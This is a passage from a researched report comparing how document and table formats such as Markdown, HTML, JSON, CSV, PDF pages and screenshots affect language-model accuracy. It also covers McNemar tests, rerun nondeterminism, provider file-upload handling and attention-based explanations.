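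One possible explanation is how Kim and colleagues flattened merged cells for Markdown, which the paper does not describe. If they repeated the label in every column it covers, the Markdown version held the same information as the HTML, and we would expect equal scores. If they left blanks, models had to infer which columns each label covered. The Markdown tables averaged 217 tokens and the LTEM tables 228. This fits blanks slightly better, because a repeated label is usually at least as long as the `<<` it replaces, but it is weak evidence because LTEM also adds other markup.

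The selection of questions may also have hidden a difference between formats. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-4-mini, both gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini. This checked for errors in the answers, but it also removed questions that were too hard for small models. According to the prompt templates, the small models worked from a list of cells that stated each cell's position and span, so the filter would not have specifically removed questions that are hard only in Markdown. But the remaining questions were easy. Large models answered about 94 percent of them correctly under the number rule, which left little room for any format to do better than the others.

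HiTab's questions did not pass through this filter and were much harder for models. Markdown still scored only 1.0 point below HTML on HiTab under the wording rule and 0.4 points below under the number rule, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In many tables, a model can probably infer what a header covers from repeated labels and from what the numbers mean, as a person can with the dosage table.

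In a smaller but more direct test of syntax, Kim and colleagues changed one piece of LTEM's notation at a time, for example writing `{c:2}` instead of `<<`, while keeping the content and structure the same. They gave GPT-5 both versions of 264 to 400 questions. Scores differed by 0.3 to 1.8 points across the five comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The samples are too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but nothing suggests that how a merge is written matters much once it is explicit.

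The formats differed far more when models had to write tables. Three models rebuilt HiTab tables from plain-language descriptions, and the researchers scored the output from 0 to 1 on how closely its text matched a reference table in the same format. HTML scored 0.913, LaTeX 0.749 and Markdown 0.549. A format that is adequate for reading complex tables can therefore be a poor choice for writing them, although the long stretches of identical tags in HTML tables may inflate HTML's score.

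### Tables from telecommunications standards

*TeleTables* tests formats on real tables with expert-checked questions. Researchers at Huawei took 2,220 tables from 13 mobile network specifications. They extracted each table as HTML, converted the HTML to JSON and Markdown, and saved an image of the original layout. A vision model then compared the text versions with the image. More than a quarter of the tables have multi-level headers, and 38 percent have footnotes that qualify the values.

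The benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question 16 times, and only its most frequent answer counted. This gives a fairly stable score, but it hides how often individual answers differed from the most frequent one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | – |
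| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | – |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | – |

HTML was the best single format for five of the seven models, and Markdown was best for the two Llama models. The researchers suggest that HTML does well because it marks spans explicitly and is common in training data, and that the Llama models may have seen more Markdown. They did not test either explanation.

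The gaps between text formats are small, from 0.4 to 3.4 points. With 500 questions and accuracy around 85 percent, two scores must differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming the answers are independent. The paper reports no significance tests. HTML's lead across five models is mild evidence in its favour, but it is weaker than five independent results would be because the models all answered the same questions.

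The selection of questions may also have affected this comparison. The researchers had one model try to answer each difficult question from the HTML and JSON versions, and discarded the questions it never got right. They then had a smaller model try the same versions, and discarded the questions it usually got right. The first step favours questions that can be answered from HTML and JSON, while the second removes those that are easy in these formats, so the net effect is unclear.

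The type of question mattered much more than the format. With its best input, Qwen3-32B averaged 94.7 percent on direct lookups but 62.5 percent on questions that combined several conditions. Its scores on the three text formats differed by only 1.6 points. Markdown used 42 percent fewer tokens than HTML but led to about eight more wrong answers in 500.

Giving a model the same table in two formats helped the weaker models most. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 57.4 percent with Markdown alone to 62.6 percent with Markdown and JSON, while Qwen3-32B's score rose 0.6 points when JSON was added to HTML.

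Both models did clearly worse with page images than with HTML. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.4 points lower, and Gemma 27B scored 27.2 points lower. When the models received both the image and the HTML, they scored about the same as with HTML alone. The information was in the images, so the lower scores came from a failure to read them, at least by these two models, which are now old.

### Scanned pages and extracted text

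*OfficeQA Pro* provides evidence on how stronger models handle page images. The benchmark has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of United States Treasury Bulletins published since 1939. Many require a calculation from several tables, and an answer must match the reference exactly.

Besides comparing HTML with Markdown tables, the researchers gave each model the pages needed to answer the question, so it did not have to search for them. They provided the pages either as PDFs or as text from a converter made by Databricks, the company behind the benchmark. They had removed the hidden text layer that many PDFs contain, so the models had to read the PDFs visually.

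| Model | PDF pages (%) | Converted text (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1 | 57.1 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 56.4 | 3.8 |

All three models did better with text. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, a gap on only 133 questions must reach about 12 points to stand out from chance. Only the result for Claude Opus 4.6 is clear by itself. Many errors with PDFs came from nested tables and old scans. GPT-5.4 did about 15 percent worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on questions about later ones.

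Databricks has an interest in showing that its converter helps, but the choice of questions worked against that result. The researchers had removed every question that two earlier agents both answered correctly from the converted text, so at least one of those agents had failed on each remaining question.

When agents searched the whole collection, converted text again outperformed PDFs by 6 to 20 points. This result compares converters rather than formats, because none of the agents looked at the PDF pages directly. They extracted the text themselves with other software, such as character recognition tools.

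### Whole web pages

Results from whole web pages seem to contradict both findings, because HTML did badly and images did well. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores about seven million Wikipedia articles as 30 million screenshots. For each question, it retrieves the three most relevant screenshots and passes them to a model that can read images. The text system used for comparison extracts the words from each page, splits them into chunks and retrieves three chunks.

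With the same search model in both systems, screenshots scored higher than text on all six benchmarks. Accuracy was 73.8 percent with screenshots and 71.6 percent with text on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; 47.0 versus 42.5 percent on questions whose answers are in Wikipedia tables; and 70.3 versus 59.0 percent on LiveVQA, which asks about news photographs. Training the search model further on screenshots raised the SimpleQA score to 78.8 percent.

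These results combine two effects: the format of the stored pages affects what the system finds, and the format given to the model affects how well it reads what was found. Wang and colleagues separated the effects by changing one format at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Format searched | Format read | SimpleQA | LiveVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Screenshot | 73.8 | 70.3 |
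| Screenshot | Text recognised from the screenshot | 72.2 | 64.5 |
| Text | Text | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Text | Image of that text | 67.4 | 56.6 |
| Text | HTML | 59.8 | 56.6 |

When the system searched text, the model scored lower with an image of that text than with the text itself, by 4.2 points on SimpleQA and 2.4 on LiveVQA. This agrees with the other two studies. When the system searched screenshots, the model scored higher with the screenshot than with text recognised from it. The gap was only 1.6 points on SimpleQA, which could be chance with 1,000 questions, but a clear 5.8 points on LiveVQA. LiveVQA's questions are about photographs, which appear in the screenshot but not in the recognised text, so conversion loss is a likely reason for that gap.

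Most of the advantage of screenshots came from better search. For example, when asked what day Salvador Dalí's mother died, the text system ranked the summary box of Dalí's article first because it contains his name and dates of birth and death. It ranked the paragraph with the answer twelfth, too low for the model to receive it. The screenshot system ranked it third. Wang and colleagues attribute 55 percent of the text system's failures to poor ranking and 37 percent to answers missing from the extracted text. In the other 8 percent, the model received the answer but still got the question wrong.

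Format caused some of those few reading errors. In the text extracted from a list of mathematics prizes, years, prize categories and names all appeared as dashed items in one long list. When asked about 1996, the model named the person who had received an honourable mention in 1995. It answered correctly from the screenshot, which grouped the names under their years.

The choice of text extractor had a larger effect than most changes of format. On SimpleQA, accuracy was 71.6 percent with Trafilatura, a general tool for web pages, and 60.7 percent with a tool made for Wikipedia's own markup. A comparison of text with screenshots therefore depends heavily on which extractor is used.

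### Did HTML itself cause the loss?

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model scored 59.8 percent on SimpleQA with HTML, compared with 71.6 percent with text. For each text chunk that the search had found, they looked up the matching HTML in the original page. The HTML was 3.8 times as long on average, at 28,941 characters instead of 7,601. They argue that the tags diluted the facts and made them harder for the model to find.

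Two details make the size of this loss uncertain. The researchers cut each HTML passage at 30,000 characters, which may have removed the answer from some long passages. The HTML test is also described as using Qwen3-VL-4B as the reading model, while the standard text result came from Qwen3.5-4B. With text, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.0 percent on SimpleQA and 55.9 percent on LiveVQA. If Qwen3-VL-4B also read the HTML, the loss on SimpleQA shrinks to 9.2 points, and HTML scored 0.7 points higher than text on LiveVQA.

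Wang and colleagues also built a version that searched and read HTML throughout. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its accuracy was 26.5 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for text. The same model scored 30.4 percent with no documents, so retrieving HTML made its answers less accurate.

The researchers again blame the tags, noting that the HTML version found the right article slightly more often. But it may not have found the right part of the article. The HTML version divided Wikipedia into 25.7 million chunks and the text version into 15.7 million, so an HTML chunk held less of an article on average. The model received three chunks in either case, so some of the loss may come from missing content. That would not explain why accuracy fell below the level without documents, which suggests that the retrieved HTML also distracted the model.

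### Length, markup and the model

The conflicting results for HTML largely reflect two kinds of input. *TeleTables* gave the model one table as clean HTML, averaging 1,224 tokens, and nearly all the markup described the table's structure. A passage from a web page also contains links, citation markers and style attributes, which seldom help answer a question. HTML therefore does more harm as documents get longer and contain more unrelated markup, while it helps only with tables that need it. This explanation fits the smaller loss on news pages, which are shorter and simpler than Wikipedia articles.

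The studies also differ in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues tested HTML only with models of about four billion parameters, and tags may distract small models more easily. In *TeleTables*, the smallest model in the format comparison gained nothing from HTML, while most of the larger ones gained a little. Neither study shows how a leading model from late 2026 would handle a long, untidy web page in HTML.

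Differences between models can't fully explain the results for images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.4 points lower with images than with HTML in *TeleTables*, but in Wang and colleagues' system it scored 74.5 percent with screenshots and 69.4 percent with text. In *TeleTables*, the model received the correct table, and a complete text version was available. In Wang and colleagues' system, the screenshots helped find the right passage, and the text had lost some of the tables.

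Models have also become better at reading images. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scored close to 70 percent with text. With screenshots, accuracy rose from 43.9 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B to about 75 percent for the Qwen3.6 models. In a separate test, halving the number of pixels lowered a small model's accuracy from 90.5 to 85.4 percent until the researchers trained it on reduced images. Resolution also determines how many tokens an image uses. A screenshot used about 875, while an image of a table in *TeleTables* used 11,607.

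If a table is converted intact, the choice of text format usually changes average accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and Markdown is a reasonable default where cost matters. HTML is safer when an answer depends on merged cells that repeated labels can't make clear. Exceptions such as Qwen3-235B with LaTeX are large enough to justify testing the formats on the model in use. The table below summarises the comparisons and gives the gap between the best and worst formats in percentage points.

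| Study | Task | Models | Best format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 4,356 questions on synthetic tables | Five large models, averaged | LTEM, with HTML and Markdown within 0.3 | 3.6, or 0.5 without LaTeX |
| Kim and colleagues | 515 questions on HiTab tables | The same five | HTML | 2.9 |
| *TeleTables* | 500 questions, text formats | Seven open models | HTML for five, Markdown for two | 0.4 to 3.4 |
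| *TeleTables* | The same questions, with images included | Two open models | HTML | 8.4 and 27.2 |
| *OfficeQA Pro* | 133 questions, correct pages supplied | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Converted text, compared with PDF pages | 3.8 to 21.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 SimpleQA questions, passages found by text search | Small Qwen models | Text, compared with images and HTML | 11.8 |

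## Whether steady average scores hide changed answers

Most of the comparisons between Markdown, HTML and the other text formats used average accuracy, and the averages were usually close. Individual answers can still change between formats, because gains on some documents can offset losses on others. A bank can therefore use an average to estimate how many of its decisions will be right, but not to tell whether a particular applicant would get the same decision in another format.

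### How much change equal scores allow

Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 documents, first in format A and then in format B, and gets 80 right both times. If it gets the same 80 right, the format changed none of the results. But the model might get all 20 of the documents it missed in A right in B, and miss 20 others. Correctness would then differ on 40 documents, while the average score would be 80% in both formats.

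Any even number from 0 to 40 is possible. In general, if p and q are the accuracies in the two formats, the share of documents whose correctness changes has these limits:

```
smallest share = |p − q|
largest share  = the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)
```

If a model is 95 percent accurate in both formats, at most 10 percent of its results can change between them. At 60 percent accuracy, up to 80 percent can. This supports part of the capability argument, since few results can change unnoticed when a model is very accurate. If errors in the two formats were independent, 32 percent of results would change at 80 percent accuracy. The actual figure is usually lower because models tend to get difficult documents wrong in both formats.

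### Testing the difference on the same documents

Now suppose that 12 documents are right only in format A and 8 are right only in format B. The gap in accuracy is 4 points, and 20 results have changed. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. It ignores the documents that are right in both formats or wrong in both. If the formats are equally accurate, each of the 20 changed results is equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses come out at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time:

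```
p = 2 × P(at least 12 heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 0.252 = 0.50
```

The difference in accuracy is therefore not significant. With 20 changed results, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 15 to 5. Fewer changes can be enough if they are more one-sided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases in which one method fixes 8 errors and introduces 1, for a p-value of 0.04.

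McNemar's test checks whether two formats differ in accuracy, not whether they produce the same answers. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) gives a real example in which numerical precision changed rather than formatting. Rane ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 benchmark questions, then ran it again with some intermediate results stored at lower precision to save memory. Compared with one of the original runs, 124 questions had a different result, with 63 going from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Accuracy was therefore almost unchanged, and the p-value was 0.93.

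### Markdown and JSON on medical exam questions

A similar pattern appears in the Anthropic workflow that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested on MedQA. Accuracy was 55.43 percent with Markdown and 57.16 percent with JSON, but the two formats led to different decisions in 16.14 percent of cases. On 250 questions, that is about 4 more right answers with JSON and about 40 changed decisions.

Some of the 40 changes may have replaced one wrong option with another, so the published figures limit the possible splits for McNemar's test but don't give the exact one. If every change affected correctness, about 22 would have favoured JSON and 18 would have gone against it, giving a p-value of 0.64. If only 4 changes affected correctness, all in favour of JSON, the p-value would be 0.125. The difference in accuracy isn't significant in either case.

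The 16.14 percent disagreement between Markdown and JSON is slightly too high to fit the other figures. Compared with plain text, 4.54 percent of decisions changed with Markdown and 10.71 percent with JSON. Whenever Markdown and JSON disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with plain text, so they could disagree on at most 15.25 percent of questions. The 16.14 percent figure probably comes from a slightly different set of runs. The discrepancy is about two questions in 250 and doesn't affect the argument.

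The workflow's low accuracy left far more room for hidden answer changes than a strong current model's accuracy would. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 15 configurations of generative models for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). The configurations scored between 78.32 and 96.86 percent on MedQA. A model that scored 96.86 percent in two formats could change its answer on at most 6.3 percent of the questions.

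### The objection that changes are ordinary randomness

None of these counts shows that format caused the changes. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to every document 95 percent of the time, whatever the format. Four runs, one in each of four formats, all give the usual answer with this probability:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81
```

Even if format had no effect, about 19 documents in 100 would look inconsistent. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report an average inconsistency of 41.33 percent across groups of four responses, one per format. Chance alone could produce that figure if each run departed from the usual answer about 12.5 percent of the time. A rate of about 8.4 percent could produce the 16.14 percent inconsistency they found between Markdown and JSON. Chance differences become more likely as more responses are compared. Hua and colleagues found that correctness was the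 same under all twelve of their templates for 73 percent of questions, which a departure rate of 2.6 percent could explain.

This calculation treats all documents alike, as does the random baseline that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used. If 90 documents in 100 never changed and the other 10 varied randomly between two equally likely answers, the average departure rate would still be 5 percent, but only about 9 documents would look inconsistent over four runs, instead of 19. To settle the objection, researchers therefore have to rerun the same documents rather than assume a rate of randomness.

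### Reruns at temperature zero

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, but identical input still often produces different output. The wording changes much more often than the answer. When Rane restarted the same model with the same questions, 24.56 percent of the texts changed but only 1.38 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Sending the questions in a different order raised these figures to 29.00 and 1.72 percent.

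Long answers vary more than short ones. In Rane's reordered runs, about 6 percent of results changed on MATH500, which needs long derivations, compared with 0.4 percent or less on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found a similar pattern when identical runs were compared, with changes of at most 1 percent on short classification tasks and up to 9.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

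Judgements vary more than factual answers in some models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same grading requests to two OpenAI models. At temperature 0, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, the figures were 13.3 and 13.9 percent. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial models repeatedly analysed the same simulated data. Two runs of the same model reached different conclusions 12, 15 or 20 percent of the time, depending on the model.

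Freyer and colleagues ran their MedQA test three times with 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of free text. All three answers agreed on 92.30 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the model. The researchers did not repeat the test with generative models, so the result is only a rough guide to how much answers would vary in a document workflow.

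In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rerunning the same prompt with the effect of changing it slightly. They gave three models 150 requests that each required a correctly written tool call, and ran each request ten times at temperature zero. They also tried four versions of the prompt, for example with extra spaces removed or labels around the request. The table shows the percentage of results that switched between right and wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

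| Model | At least once in ten reruns | Between two reruns | Between two prompt versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 to 4.4 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini, changing the prompt altered clearly more results than rerunning the same prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the prompt altered about as many results as rerunning it. Average accuracy never differed by more than 2 points between prompt versions. These tests changed only the prompts, not the documents.

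### Why identical input gives different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round to limited precision as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the probability of each token. According to *MarginGate* (2026), this seldom changes the chosen token, and only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied.

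One changed token can still alter everything after it. In one of Rane's examples, the model correctly answered 26 to a word problem every time it ran with the original settings. When a setting that should only have affected speed was changed, the first 46 percent of the text stayed the same. Then the model added one extra word while restating the problem, and it calculated 13.

Rane tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Restarting the model and reordering the questions then changed none of the 3,380 texts. The software slowed the model by about 4 percent, but *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52 percent on another system.

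Most people who use a model through a provider can't choose how its servers process their requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the starting value for a program's random choices, doesn't help with rounding either. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

### Subtracting the rerun baseline in each format

To correct for randomness, researchers can run each document at least twice in both formats. Let D be the share of documents on which a run in format A and a run in format B give different answers. Let R(A) and R(B) be the rerun baselines in the two formats. The excess is the change that randomness doesn't explain:

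```
excess = D − (R(A) + R(B)) / 2
```

If a document gets a "yes" in a yes-or-no decision with probability p in format A and q in format B, the formula gives an expected excess of (p − q)². This is positive when the format changes the probability and zero otherwise, however random the answers are.

The formula needs a baseline from each format because one format can produce more random answers than another. Suppose a loan application always gets a "yes" in Markdown but only half the time in CSV. A Markdown run and a CSV run then disagree 50 percent of the time. The rerun baselines are 0 percent in Markdown and 50 percent in CSV, so subtracting their average leaves an excess of 25 percentage points. Subtracting only the CSV baseline would leave zero and hide the format effect, while subtracting only the Markdown baseline would leave 50 points and count all the randomness in CSV as a consistent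 change of decision.

In the OpenAI workflow on Construct, agreement between the three runs fell from more than 95 percent to 14 percent with CSV, so a baseline from any other format would have been useless for CSV.

The 14 percent agreement is also surprisingly low given the workflow's 69.93 percent accuracy with CSV. If the three runs had been independent, all three would have been right on at least 0.70³, or 34 percent, of the records. For agreement to be as low as 14 percent at this accuracy, most records must have had exactly one wrong answer in three. This would happen if one round of CSV tests failed on most files while the other two went about as well as the Markdown tests.

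Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that CSV makes the model's reasoning more random. The published figures aren't enough to confirm that a round failed, but if one did, the main problem was an intermittent fault in the workflow, not a general inability to read CSV. In either case, the average hides the pattern of errors.

A baseline can be unreliable. Rane restarted the same model three times, and the number of results that differed between two runs ranged from 25 to 62. When Rane used the two most similar runs as the baseline, an automatic check rejected the third, although nothing in the setup had changed. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs, including some with the requests in a different order.

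Recent models still change more answers when the format changes than when the same prompt is rerun. In the October 2026 test by Zhang, Ye and Zha, the difference for Qwen3.8-27B was about 4 to 7 percent of answers, assuming that reruns changed answers equally often in every format. Average accuracy hardly differed between formats.

If answers change more often between formats than between repeated runs on the same input, the change of input affected them, but markup isn't necessarily the reason. When two answers have nearly equal probability, adding a space might have the same effect as switching from CSV to JSON. Comparing the format change with a trivial edit in the same format would help separate a format effect from general sensitivity to small changes.

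### Hidden changes from irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang made such a correction in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), a study of eight recent models. They tested the effect of adding irrelevant text before benchmark questions, not of changing the format. Their results are therefore evidence about whether average scores can hide changed answers, but not about how often formatting causes those changes.

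Each added text was about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words made from random letters. The researchers used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, at a temperature of 1. The 20 runs with added text used ten different texts, twice each.

Their main measure, *instability*, is the average size of the change in a question's accuracy, regardless of direction. If one question went from 60 to 40 percent right and another from 40 to 60, average accuracy would not change but instability would be 20 points. Instability compares success rates over 20 runs, whereas a flip rate compares pairs of single answers. The researchers also measured the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives results for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage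 points after subtracting an estimate of random variation.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average stayed the same because gains on other questions offset a drop in accuracy of about 20 points on the worst tenth. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the six models, which fits the view that stronger models are less sensitive. However, GPT-5.4 was much less stable than GPT-5.5, even though it was slightly more accurate without the added text.

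The researchers estimated randomness only from runs without the added text. They attributed 2.1 of the 6.7 points of instability first observed in GPT-5.4 to randomness. If the added text also made answers more random, that estimate is too low. Choosing the worst questions after seeing the results also exaggerates the drop, because some of them did badly by chance.

A second analysis used half the runs to pick the worst tenth and the other half to measure the drop, which avoids both problems. The drop was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, so the large losses on some questions were not just chance.

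The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a developer could not use one model to find the questions on which another model's answers would change. Answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model answered inconsistently without the added text, but this inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

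Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a low level of reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's disadvantage against GPT-5.5. Higher levels did not steadily reduce the drop, and some questions still got much worse.

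## Where in the system the difference arises

Reruns can show that a change of format altered an answer, but not which part of the workflow was responsible. The software that handles the upload may have given the model different text. If the text was equivalent, the model may have failed to link a value to a distant header, relied on the wrong formatting marks, or handled the format poorly because it was rare in the training data. More than one of these causes can apply.

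### File handling

Providers process file types differently, which can determine whether the model receives the part of a file that contains the answer. The table draws on OpenAI's API documentation, OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* as it stood in June 2026, Anthropic's developer guides and Google's *Document understanding*.

| Service | Markdown and JSON | CSV | PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
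| OpenAI API | Extracted text | Up to 1,000 rows, with a summary and header details | Text and page images |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Text up to a limit, the rest through search | Usually opened with Python code | Text and images if attached to a prompt |
| Claude API | Plain text | Plain text, or a code tool | Text and page images |
| Gemini API | Ordinary text | Ordinary text | Read visually |

Suppose an insurer has a table of 3,000 claims and asks about claim 2,500 through OpenAI's API. If the table is a CSV file, the model doesn't receive that row because it is past the first 1,000. If the table is a JSON file, the API extracts the text, with no documented row limit. The model would therefore do better on this question with the JSON file, even if it read both formats equally well.

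ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of an uploaded text document into the model's input, starting from the beginning, and leaves the rest in a search index. In Nandakishore's count, stock trades took about 25 tokens per row in Markdown and 32 in compact JSON. At those rates, about 4,400 rows would fit in Markdown but only 3,400 in JSON. With the JSON file, the model would receive the last thousand of those 4,400 rows only if a search retrieved them.

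Adding a second document can remove part of the first from the model's input. If several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT Enterprise first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains.

Using code improves the answers to some questions but hurts others. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT Enterprise, when asked to translate a CSV file with ten rows of text, will try to use a Python library, which is less accurate than the model's own translation. But it treats a table of transactions in JSON as plain text, so a user who wants calculations has to ask for the code tool.

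The rules also differ between products from the same company. ChatGPT Enterprise processes the images in a PDF attached to a prompt, but extracts only the text if the user stores the same PDF as a project file. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* tells users of the Claude app to enable code execution before uploading an Excel file, whereas developers using the API convert such files to text themselves. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists only PDF and TXT files as documents that users can add.

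Providers also change these rules. OpenAI's API began accepting Word, PowerPoint, CSV and Excel files around 24 February 2026. One developer wrote in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Responses API now has expanded file input types* that certain links to PDFs had worked on 23 February but produced errors from the next day. PDF page images default to high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models, and to low detail for earlier ones.

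The documentation shows that file handling differs by format, but not that this caused the failures Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found. Each of their files held a single case, so a 1,000-row limit could not have removed anything. The best evidence that file handling was the cause comes from comparing two studies. CSV uploads lowered scores by up to 56 points in commercial workflows, but in the test by Zhang, Ye and Zha, where the tables reached the models intact, CSV was never more than 1.7 points behind the best of the four common formats. This makes it unlikely that commas alone caused the large losses, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

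The worst format varied across the four workflows, but the model and the file handling both changed from one workflow to the next, so either could be the cause. The Google and Anthropic workflows both inserted parsed text into the model's input, yet only Anthropic's lost much accuracy with CSV.

### A header stated once or in every row

In a long Markdown, CSV or LaTeX table, thousands of tokens can separate a value from its column name, while JSON usually repeats the name beside every value. If models have trouble linking distant tokens, JSON should have an advantage that grows with the length of the table.

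Researchers have looked for the source of the difference in a model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation. Each of a model's many layers computes its own weights. *TABQAWORLD* (April 2026) measured attention in a compressed version of Qwen3-VL-8B just before it answered questions about Wikipedia tables, and averaged the weights over all 36 layers.

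| Measure | JSON | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Tokens in the table | 469 | 416 | 417 |
| Of these, tokens of structure | 231 | 147 | 121 |
| Attention per header token, divided by attention per data token | 1.29 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Attention per table token, as a share of the prompt average (%) | 51.6 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| Spread of attention over the table (entropy) | 4.71 | 5.13 | 5.14 |

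With JSON, the model gave more attention to the table and concentrated it on fewer tokens. The researchers conclude that accuracy was slightly higher with JSON because it repeats the column names in each row, so the model can interpret each row separately without going back to a distant header.

The accuracy gap is too small to need an explanation. The three scores correspond to 143, 140 and 141 correct answers out of 198, so JSON leads by two or three questions.

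The attention figures also give the theory only partial support. The researchers treat JSON's low ratio of header attention to data attention as a sign that the model links names and values more easily. But within each format, the ratio was higher when the model answered correctly. In Markdown, for example, it was 2.3 for correct answers and 1.6 for incorrect ones. In LaTeX and Markdown, the model also gave the table less attention when it was right. JSON's low ratio may simply result from averaging, since the many copies of a name share the attention that a single copy would receive.

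A breakdown by table size tests the theory more directly. The accuracy figures below, in percent, combine results from several models and three datasets.

| Table size (tokens) | JSON | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| 41–263 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| 264–375 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| 376–510 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| 513–816 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
| 817–1,695 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| 1,720–94,774 | 45.7 | 47.0 |

JSON led only on the smallest tables, where the header is closest to the data. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The size groups contain different mixes of questions, but Markdown still led in five of the six groups.

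Results for individual models also count against a general advantage for JSON. *TABQAWORLD* tested four models on two newer datasets, MMQA and MMTU. Without the system's planning step, Markdown beat JSON in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset and tied in one. The largest gap was for GPT-5.4 on MMTU, where Markdown scored 64.6 percent and JSON scored 46.5 percent. Repetition may still help with some questions. In the attention study, JSON did better on questions that asked for a sum or a person, and worse on questions that required comparing or ordering several rows.

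HTML also states each header once but puts more markup between the header and the later rows, so it provides another check. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) converted the tables in 2,000 test items from Markdown to HTML. Attention was more widely spread with HTML, probably because the tags added tokens. Yet when five models answered directly, their scores differed by only 0.6 to 2.1 points between the formats, and three of them scored higher with HTML. The largest difference was 4 points in favour of Markdown, for Llama-3.1-8B reasoning step by step.

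The researchers also plotted the models' internal states and found that the states for the two formats became more alike in deeper layers. They suggest that early layers process the markup and later ones the meaning. This would explain the similar scores, but a two-dimensional plot shows only roughly how similar the states are.

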